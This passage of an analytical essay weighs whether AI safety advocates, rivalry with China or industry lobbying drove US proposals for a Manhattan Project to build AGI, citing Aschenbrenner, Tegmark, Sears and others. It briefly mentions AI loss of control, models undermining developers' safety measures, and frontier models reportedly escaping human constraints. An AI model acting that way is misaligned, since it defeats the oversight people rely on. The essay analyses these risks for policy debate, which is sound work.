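Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 15 per cent and lowers the chance that China is first by 30 points. If a Chinese lead is a fifth as bad as losing control, the race is a mistake, because it does 10 points of harm and prevents only 6. If a Chinese lead is half as bad, the race prevents 15 points of harm and is worthwhile. The race breaks even if a Chinese lead is a third as bad. The table adds three more cases, also with invented numbers.

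| Assumption | Added chance of losing control | Reduction in chance of a Chinese lead | Badness of a Chinese lead | Harm added against harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First case | 10 points | 30 points | 1/5 | 10 against 6 | Don't race |
| A Chinese lead is worse | 10 points | 30 points | 1/2 | 10 against 15 | Race |
| China would probably hold back if America did | 10 points | 10 points | 1/2 | 10 against 5 | Don't race |
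| America uses its lead for safety work | 4 points | 30 points | 1/5 | 4 against 6 | Race |
| Nine in ten AGI projects lose control | 10 points | 3 points | 1/2 | 10 against 1.5 | Don't race |

The third case shows why China's likely response matters so much. If American restraint would probably lead to Chinese restraint, racing prevents less harm than it seems to. The fourth case is roughly Aschenbrenner's position, that a race might be safe enough if the winner really used its lead to be careful. The last case is close to Tegmark's position. If nine in ten projects lose control of their AGI, then lowering the chance of China being first by 30 percentage points lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by only three, because China would have lost control of its system in the other 27. Since most projects fail in this case, the harm from racing could easily be greater than the 10 points shown.

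A commenter called Noosphere89 thought the main disagreement was over whether to fear loss of control more than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considered the second much more likely. Another reader pointed out that the two sides might have the same view of authoritarian governments and agree, for example, that there is a 60 per cent chance of permanent authoritarianism if people keep control of AI. Someone who thinks people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control would then put the overall risk of permanent authoritarianism at 54 per cent, while someone who gives them a 20 per cent chance would put it at 12 per cent and spend far more effort on the control problem.

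Tegmark replied that even someone who feared dictatorship much more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. In his view, both countries could keep improving controllable AI while mutual nuclear deterrence prevented either from conquering the other. Aschenbrenner and Amodei doubt that nuclear deterrence would survive a rival's superhuman AI.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that the race itself starts a war, which would count against racing in every row. Its most important input, how much a lead would change the chance of losing control, is missing from the argument for a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one, but he does not estimate the effect of either.

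## The case that safety advocates fed the race

Aschenbrenner and Amodei openly called for an American lead, but the charge against safety advocates also covers people who never wanted a race and said so. The strongest version of the charge is that safety writers taught officials to see AGI as something a country could win, offered the Manhattan Project as a model, and gave credible testimony about AI's power, which officials acted on while ignoring the warnings that came with it.

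The claim that safety advocates fed the race is about causes, and someone can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. Suppose a chemist warns the public that people can make bombs from a common fertiliser, and a listener who had never heard of this makes one. The listener would not have built the bomb without the warning, so the warning was a cause. Whether the chemist is to blame depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether a more careful warning would have protected people just as well. Several popular replies to the charge against safety advocates address only blame.

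### A race needs a finish line

The commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI but not for quantum computers, although it wanted federal money for both. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many safety advocates read, offers a possible explanation in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors and founders rich but barely changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. A country two years behind in an ordinary technology has a slightly worse version of it. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't.

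Alexander thought AI would resemble the bomb only if there were a threshold beyond which a system rapidly improved itself. He suspected that people had picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, and had repeated it without noticing the assumption behind it.

Safety writers did much to popularise that assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was warning about machines that nobody could control, but the term also describes an advantage that a government could gain. Without some idea of this kind, the commissioners could still have asked for more AI funding, but they would have had no defined goal to race towards.

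The best reply is that people who argue for racing could have got the idea elsewhere. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) credits the term AGI to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin in 2007 and says that OpenAI brought it into the mainstream in 2018. Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, so he is hardly a safety advocate. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that people who argue for racing tend to avoid Bostrom's phrase. Amodei, for instance, wrote of "robust military superiority".

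This reply seriously weakens the claim that the proposal would not have existed without safety writers, but they could still have contributed to it indirectly. Belsunces Gonçalves counts Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, among the prominent proponents of AGI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, teasing Yudkowsky about how many founders of AGI companies his work had inspired. If his work did inspire them, some of what the companies told officials originated in safety writers' warnings about AI.

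### The Manhattan Project as a model for safety

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023, eighteen months before the commission's report. He set out the details a week later in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

Hammond wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Officials would sort research into three tiers. Companies could do low-risk work freely, would need outside audits for models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, and could do the riskiest training only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks. The project would also fund research into how large models work internally.

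Hammond did not want to slow AI down. He chose the Manhattan Project analogy because the wartime project had tried to master the atomic bomb, not delay it. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, which he called "pocket change" for the government. With several billion dollars, he argued, officials could train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, and learn how they failed years before companies built them. Hammond admitted that this could produce a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions.

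Three days later, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would recruit the best minds to make AI safe before anyone built AGI. By October 2024, many people were asking whether the government needed a Manhattan Project for AI, either to advance the technology or to constrain it, according to Poneman's *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024).

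The two uses could also merge. After the commission had reported, Judd Rosenblatt, a technology executive who campaigns for alignment research, wrote an opinion piece for the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How Trump can make AI safe*. He agreed with the commission that America needed a Manhattan Project for AI, provided that it gave priority to alignment as well as capabilities, and he promised that the project would preserve American technological supremacy. His article came too late to influence the recommendation, but it shows that someone sincerely worried about control could endorse the commission's central idea.

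Hammond himself gave the best reply when he called "a Manhattan Project for X" a cliché of American politics. A commission that wanted a big government program didn't need safety advocates to think of the name. This argument is close to conclusive about why the commission chose the name, but only about the name. Hammond is also a doubtful example of a safety advocate. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, one of the hosts contrasted his perspective with that of the show's many guests from AI safety.

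His plan resembles the commission's in one respect besides the name, since both would spend public money to push AI further than the market would. But he mostly proposed supervising the companies, and the commission's plan included none of that supervision.

### Warnings as evidence of power

Safety advocates also told officials directly how powerful AI might become. In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has warned about loss of control for years, testified to a Senate committee. Russell (2023) told the senators that "competence is the problem", meaning that the danger comes from the machine's ability, as it does for a person losing to a better chess program. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of his testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, says many researchers feel that AGI is on the horizon and might exceed people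 in every relevant respect, that safe AGI would bring enormous benefits, and that scientists don't yet understand how to control it.

Officials may find a warning of this kind more persuasive than a sales pitch, because they have less reason to discount a professor who asks them to restrain his own field than a company that praises its own product.

The political scientist Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that visions of an AI paradise and warnings of an AI apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. His objection rests partly on his view that the chance of AGI by 2027, or even by 2041, is approximately zero, so the warnings spread a false belief. The pace of recent progress makes that view hard to defend. If the warnings were broadly accurate, the complaint has to be that safety advocates told officials something true before the officials would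 have learned it on their own.

Safety advocates can reply that officials would have found out anyway. One argued on the forum that, with or without warnings, the "imminent and powerful" part of AGI becomes obvious once it starts to happen. This reply is incomplete because timing also matters. If the warnings brought official interest forward by two years, they caused a race to start two years early, even if a race was certain eventually. Those two years might have been a large part of the time available for safety research.

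Warnings could also make officials more cautious. In the same week as Russell's testimony, Senator Edward Markey wrote in an opinion article, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (Markey, 2023), that America had ignored Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons and must not repeat the mistake with AI. So someone could believe in AI's power without wanting a race.

### From a threat to humanity to a threat from China

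Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), helps explain why many officials drew a different conclusion from Markey's. In this theory, the "referent object" is the thing whose survival is at stake, usually the state. A speaker who fails to convince the relevant audience has only attempted to securitize the issue.

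The size of a threat doesn't determine whether people treat it as a security matter. Air pollution from a coal plant near a border might kill ten people a year in the neighbouring country, and nobody there would expect the air force to bomb the plant. But if a missile fired from the same place killed five people, they would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, applied the theory to dangers that threaten everyone. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the forum, distinguished "humanity securitization", which aims to protect humankind, from "national securitization", which aims to protect the nation. The first can help great powers agree on restraint. When the second prevails, each government puts its own power first because it fears its rival more than the shared danger.

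He studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He thought three conditions decided which view prevailed: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had the influence and motive to frame the threat, and what political leaders already believed about it.

On this theory, safety advocates who tell a government that AI threatens human survival may help people who want a race. They persuade officials that survival is at stake and that ordinary policy won't do. Others then only have to argue that the nation, rather than humanity, is at risk, and that the threat is China rather than the machine. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* makes a similar shift. It calls AI "so promising and so dangerous" and concludes that Britain and the West must lead. It still treats AI as dangerous, but attributes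 much of the danger to AI "in the wrong hands". Kuiken made the same shift in his answer to Axios about loss of control. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI wins has "seized Washington".

Even careful safety writing could lead a reader to the commission's conclusion. In August 2022 Alexander argued that American regulation would not bind China, and asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He then conceded that an agreement with China might be easier than solving alignment, which is an argument against racing. A forum commenter thought an ordinary policy reader could still come away from the passage agreeing with the commission.

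The usual reply is that officials are responsible for their selective hearing, since they had the whole warning and chose which part to believe. This reduces the advocates' share of the blame, but it doesn't show that the warning had no effect, because officials had to hear it before they could believe part of it. The defence is also weaker if the advocates could have predicted the mistake. Sears's cases suggest that they could, at least if they knew how quickly talk of controlling atomic energy for everyone's sake had given way to an arms race.

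Sears's distinction has critics. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, asked whether his idea of security for all humanity would protect people or "globalise" power. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, treats the two kinds of security as distinct but often intertwined, since a nation can't survive the collapse of civilisation. That gives a government a selfish reason for restraint if it believes the danger is real.

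### Aschenbrenner's forecast as a self-fulfilling one

Soon after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a critic drew on securitization theory and Sears's work to argue against it in a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic rejected Aschenbrenner's claim that he was only describing what would happen, and argued that the essay was "performative", meaning that it made the dangerous world it described more likely.

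The critic first argued that Aschenbrenner was asking readers to protect the nation. By the critic's count, he used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Word counts are crude evidence of what an author means and no evidence of what his audience did. But Aschenbrenner also said the scenario that kept him awake was the theft of a model by China or another adversary on the eve of an intelligence explosion, which supports the critic's reading.

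The critic also found Aschenbrenner's argument circular. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause as "not the way" and gave this as a reason to treat AGI as a national security matter, then cited national security as a reason America could not pause. The critic thought a government project would be so expensive that it was unlikely to happen unless someone first persuaded officials that national survival depended on it, and that Aschenbrenner was therefore campaigning for the project he called inevitable.

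The critic's best point is that Aschenbrenner would have to convince the security establishment that falling behind meant ruin in order to get a lead, then persuade the same people to relax enough to spend part of it on safety. Past cases suggest this would be difficult. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

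A reader replied under a copy of the post that Aschenbrenner's claims were empirical and that critics should show they were false. That demand is fair, because an accurate forecast can still be self-fulfilling, and its author may have been right to publish it. But the forecast's accuracy doesn't settle whether it had an effect. To show an effect, the critic would have needed evidence that the forecast changed what officials did, and in the summer of 2024 there was none. The critic even noted that The Economist had discussed "situational awareness" without mentioning Aschenbrenner, and said his influence would depend largely on whether the safety community supported or opposed him.

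Others have since made the same argument about race talk in general. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge warned that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) lists the war historian Lawrence Freedman among the contributors.

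### Earlier and harsher critics of race talk

People concerned with existential risk had raised this problem years before Aschenbrenner. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. The AI Now Institute summarises the risks as including unsafe development, deeper suspicion between rivals, and even cyberattacks or attacks on AI researchers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked how to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation. Their paper is dated November 2017, and American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

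Either side can cite *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. It is good evidence that people worried about AI risk opposed race rhetoric early and prominently, since it shared the best-paper award at its conference. For the same reason, any safety-adjacent author who used that rhetoric in 2024 had little excuse for not knowing the objections to it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame the safety field much more directly. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the terms of safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". Engineers normally start from a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.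 A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets such a limit in a particular use.

AI developers use the same term for arguments that a model will not, for example, try to undermine its developer's safety measures. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such claims contain no agreed number and aren't tied to a particular use. They say officials may therefore approve systems for intelligence work or choosing targets even though those systems would fail ordinary military tests, and that the supposed race with China provides the excuse.

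These critics agree that race talk does harm, but they agree on little else. Khlaaf and Myers West regard both the arms race and existential risk as unsubstantiated and think fear of existential risk helps cause the problem, which suggests that safety advocates should stop talking about extinction. Aschenbrenner's critic on the forum thinks the existential risk is real and wants governments to fear it more, as a threat to everyone, which suggests that advocates should talk about extinction more effectively. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh took seriously both the story of a race and the possibility that the race was real.

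The co-option argument also concerns a different outcome from the commission's proposal. Khlaaf and Myers West present evidence about weak testing of existing models in military use, which could all be correct even if safety advocates had no part in a plan to build AGI. They also group together people with different aims. For the claim that the race serves as a justification, they cite, among other writings, an article by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that both men were warning that same month that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire.

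### Whether opposing a race is a defence

Hendrycks is one of many safety advocates who opposed a race. A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. But the opposition was not unanimous. One forum member remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position among effective altruists just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Another did not remember this, and both offered only personal impressions.

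Safety advocates' opposition to a race is a good defence against the charge that they wanted one, but they could still have helped cause it. Whether they did depends on the net effect of everything they said. Suppose their warnings convinced ten officials that AGI would be decisive, and their arguments against racing then persuaded eight of them to hold back. The advocates would still have added two supporters of a race. To reduce support overall, they would also have had to dissuade from racing more than two officials who already believed in AGI because of what the companies had told them. That could well have happened, but we can't infer it from the advocates' good intentions.

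The defence that a community is not answerable for one author's conclusions concerns blame, not causation. If Aschenbrenner learned his premises from safety advocates and then influenced the commission, the advocates are part of the causal history whether or not they agreed with him. They are responsible for what they did themselves, including how they received his essay. One commenter suspected that admirers had coordinated their praise for it on launch day, and thought that in 2016 the community would have stopped inviting Aschenbrenner to speak at conferences. Others attacked the essay within weeks.

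Safety advocates could warn about AGI without encouraging a race, depending on how they described the danger. A writer who calls AGI a weapon that might also go wrong gives a government a reason to acquire it and treat the risk as a problem to solve afterwards. Tegmark told governments that whoever built AGI would lose control of it, which gives them much less reason to want it. An official could find a reason to race in what he wrote only by rejecting his main claim.

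## The case that the race had other causes

People who think a race to AGI would have come without safety advocates give two different reasons. Some say the cause was structural, because the United States and China were already rivals, AI was improving fast, and governments in that position compete regardless of what essayists write. Others say it was commercial, because technology companies and defence contractors promoted a race with China, which won them contracts and helped them fight regulation. Either cause would have led to race policy whatever safety advocates had said. But the two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the structural one implies that talk of a race hardly mattered, while the commercial one implies that it was the main cause.

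### Rivalry as a sufficient cause

A government that can't tell what its rival intends may arm itself as a precaution. The rival can't tell what the new weapons are for, so it arms itself too, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that superintelligence could create an intense one, because the first country to reach it might be able to take over the world. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current measurements of its abilities are imprecise. An American official therefore can't easily rule out a secret Chinese project, and one who believes that the first country to succeed will dominate the rest will find even a small chance of such a project intolerable.

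The structural explanation requires only that American officials fear China might be racing, so it is hard to refute with evidence about China. The chronology also supports it. The American fears that Transformer dates to 2017 followed a plan from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That was five years before ChatGPT and seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who were already warning against race rhetoric, accepted that it also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's goals and the competition among industry research groups for a limited number of researchers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, likewise calls the competition real, although he questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently.

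Politicians in both parties also wanted to compete with China on AI. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by innovating faster, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who has warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere". Both men would have seen China as a competitor without hearing it from safety advocates.

Yet rivalry alone would predict crash programs for many technologies, and the commissioners proposed one only for AGI. The obvious explanation is fast technical progress, since GPT-4 made AGI seem much closer to many people who had thought it remote. But the timing fits the other explanations about equally well, because within about fifteen months of GPT-4's release, safety advocates had testified to Congress, AI companies had continued to advertise AGI as their goal, and Aschenbrenner had published his essay.

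China is a better test. Its leaders faced the same rivalry and could see the same AI progress, so if those two pressures were enough to produce race policy, the Chinese government should have shown some sign of it.

### What Beijing planned

China's 2017 AI plan called for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. It also promised more comprehensive AI laws and ethical rules. A government could pursue all of these goals without trying to build a machine more intelligent than people.

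Later plans are similar. In her history of the race story for Transformer, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in 2025, as China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. She found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also milder than the English one, as it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

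In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Scott Alexander gave electricity as one example of a technology that countries don't race to finish.

Published plans would not reveal a secret program, so how China uses its chips is better evidence. The main American approach to AGI is to train ever larger models with ever more computing power. To follow it, a state with a limited supply of advanced chips would have to concentrate them in a few places, and Liu reports no concerted effort by Beijing to do so. The speakers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* also described a system without central planning, in which firms, local governments and laboratories compete. They thought China was stronger at applying AI across many sectors than at making frontier breakthroughs.

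Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Liu points out that they have much less money for it than American companies. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Her comparison slightly overstates the gap, because it uses Zhipu, a start-up, rather than Alibaba, one of China's largest companies. She also found much less agreement in China about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. If the Chinese government agreed with them, it would have little reason to rely entirely on giant data centers to reach AGI.

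The structural explanation does not easily account for this, because the same rivalry and the same technology produced race proposals in Washington and a plan for wider use of AI in Beijing. A defender can reply that the two countries were in different positions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting on computing power made little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. On this view, China may have had good reason to compete in a different way if it expected to lose a race based on computing power.

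This is a good reply, but it changes the explanation by making race policy depend on America's advantage in chips and money as well as on rivalry. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, gave Liu a different answer. He said that Americans see reaching AGI as a heroic story in which one lab crosses a frontier into a new era, and that most Chinese discussion lacks this "epic, messianic narrative". If Webster is right, ideas caused much of the difference between the two countries, and the structural explanation doesn't allow for that.

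Some later signs fit the race story better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A country might guard its experts and subsidise the industry for ordinary commercial reasons, but it would also do both in a race.

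In November 2026, two years after the commission's report, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

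The essay shows that by late 2026 the Party was willing to publish the idea of an intelligence explosion under its own name. It warns about loss of control, so it is better evidence of caution than of racing. But American officials had heard similar warnings before the commission made its proposal, and someone in Beijing could also decide that China should be the one to build anything so powerful. An essay from 2026 also can't show what Chinese leaders believed in 2024.

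### Whether there was a race to react to

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was racing to AGI. On the day the commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked what evidence there was for this. He found no support for it in the report and then looked at Beijing's public statements. He estimated that the 1 trillion yuan target in China's 2017 plan was worth about $190 billion in current money, only somewhat more than the $155 billion that a market-research firm was already forecasting for the Chinese AI market in 2030. In July 2024 the Party had also issued a document that Sheehan called the clearest sign so far that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

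One reader welcomed Lovely's challenge but thought his evidence was poor. The reader argued that a 2017 statement was almost useless for guessing what Chinese leaders privately thought in 2024, because nearly everyone had changed their mind about AI since then. The reader added that any secret Chinese policy of racing was probably recent and would not appear in official documents. Lovely answered that he had also cited newer sources, and that the commission's failure to produce evidence was itself fairly convincing.

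Lovely's answer is somewhat persuasive, because the law lets the commissioners obtain information from the Pentagon and the CIA. But they couldn't publish secret intelligence about a Chinese project, so the absence of such evidence from their public report doesn't rule out such a project.

The reader, however, did not believe that China had been racing. The reader worried that Beijing was deciding at that moment whether to start, and that its decision depended partly on how hostile the United States looked. The reader also took DeepSeek's R1 model, then newly available in preview, as a sign that China was not far behind. If so, there was reason to doubt that America's lead was safe, but a country can be close behind without trying to reach AGI first.

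Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still thought it "far from clear" that the two countries were racing. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they thought China was not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubted that Washington had consistently raced, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That decision came in December 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2024, but it suggests that rivalry doesn't always push policy in the same direction.

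Companies were certainly racing each other. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

So in 2024, China had companies that wanted AGI and a government that had shown no public sign of organising a race to it. Much the same was true of the United States before the commission's proposal. The structural explanation could still be right, because fear of a race may be enough to start one. But anyone who accepts it has to explain why American officials feared a Chinese race with so little public evidence of one. The commercial explanation can account for that fear.

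### Who promoted the race story

The most detailed history of the race story is *When the Chips are Down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed in April 2026. According to Liu, it traces how the technology industry used the story to promote many policies, from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. Her article for Transformer, which draws on the history, compares companies' public statements, such as testimony, advertisements and submissions to government, with what the speakers stood to gain.

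The history starts with China's 2017 plan. Soon after it appeared, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States was on the edge of a contest at least as consequential as the space race. So a Pentagon contractor was paying to spread the comparison almost from the beginning.

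In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation, though two years earlier he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favour. Senators were considering new rules after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. In his testimony, Zuckerberg told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that faced different rules.

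Defence companies had more to gain from spending than from light regulation. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI and data software to armed forces, argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He said the country that integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Liu puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion.

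By 2023 other companies were citing China as a reason to oppose safety regulation. In an essay opposing such rules, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

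In the week before the commission published its report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington audience that the country faced a "compute gap". Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which was disproved when new intelligence showed that the Soviets had only four long-range missiles.

Similar arguments appeared in Congress. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the leading trade group for technology companies warned at a 2023 Senate hearing that too much regulation would harm the United States. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. It finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation with American values and hostility to China, for instance by cautioning senators against China's state-driven approach, and that a number of senators then did the same.

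That sequence is weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded the senators. Witnesses at a hearing usually speak before the senators question them, so the order would be the same if the senators had already made up their minds. Liu's evidence has a similar gap. She shows convincingly that companies told the story and had reasons to tell it, but not that officials believed it because companies told them.

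Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might have been easy to persuade because they relied on the AI industry for information. They compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged access to information, and a narrow interest in confrontation, exaggerated a foreign threat. An official who wants to know how close AGI is has to ask the companies building it, much as an official in the 1950s had to ask the air force about bombers and missiles. This gives the companies an advantage that lobbyists for farmers or steelmakers rarely have.

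### How independent this history is

The commercial explanation calls for caution because two of the paper's contributors, Liu and Hashim, have ties to a funder that is a party to this dispute. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It has paid for much of the AI safety field, so a history that blames Palantir and Meta for the race would be convenient for it.

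Liu discloses the funding from Open Philanthropy, but she still lists its grantees among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. She also counts Amodei and Aschenbrenner among the promoters of the race. Safety advocates who cite her in their defence are therefore citing an article that also blames some of their own circle.

This conclusion also has fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning about race rhetoric and *When the Chips are Down*. Rendall and colleagues quote him for their strongest claim, that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. He may well be right, but the three works partly repeat his reading of the evidence, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

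### Altman's two Manhattan Projects

Liu cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

If the report is accurate, Altman's pitch is the closest known forerunner of the commission's proposal. It had the same target, rival and historical model, and it sought public money for a private AI company seven years before the commissioners asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with such companies. The commissioners could have arrived at their proposal without Altman, and no public evidence connects the two. But his pitch shows that a company could combine all these elements for commercial reasons.

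OpenAI's leaders did not talk this way among themselves, judging by emails that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control the organisation, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". His email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and Musk himself as potential dictators, and doesn't mention China. One email about company control is weak evidence of what Altman believed about China, but it fits the official's suspicion.

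An earlier email complicates the commercial explanation. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI".

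He imagined recruiting many of the 50 or so best researchers and giving them start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December.

Altman's email gives some support to the case against safety advocates. He asked whether humanity could be stopped from building AI, which suggests he saw some reason to stop it, and he had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that February. Within three sentences he moved from that worry to the need to build AI before Google did. Aschenbrenner and Amodei later reasoned the same way about China. Even if OpenAI then persuaded Washington to race, the company was founded partly out of fear of AI.

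The same email also supports the case that the race had other causes. It doesn't mention a government program, a foreign rival or national security, and it shows that a technology investor thought of the Manhattan Project comparison on his own in 2015. He could also have had ordinary ambitions. Any founder of a competing company would say "Someone other than Google should do it", and expressing concern for humanity is a good way to recruit idealistic researchers. We can't tell from the email which motive was stronger.

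### A Manhattan Project for everything

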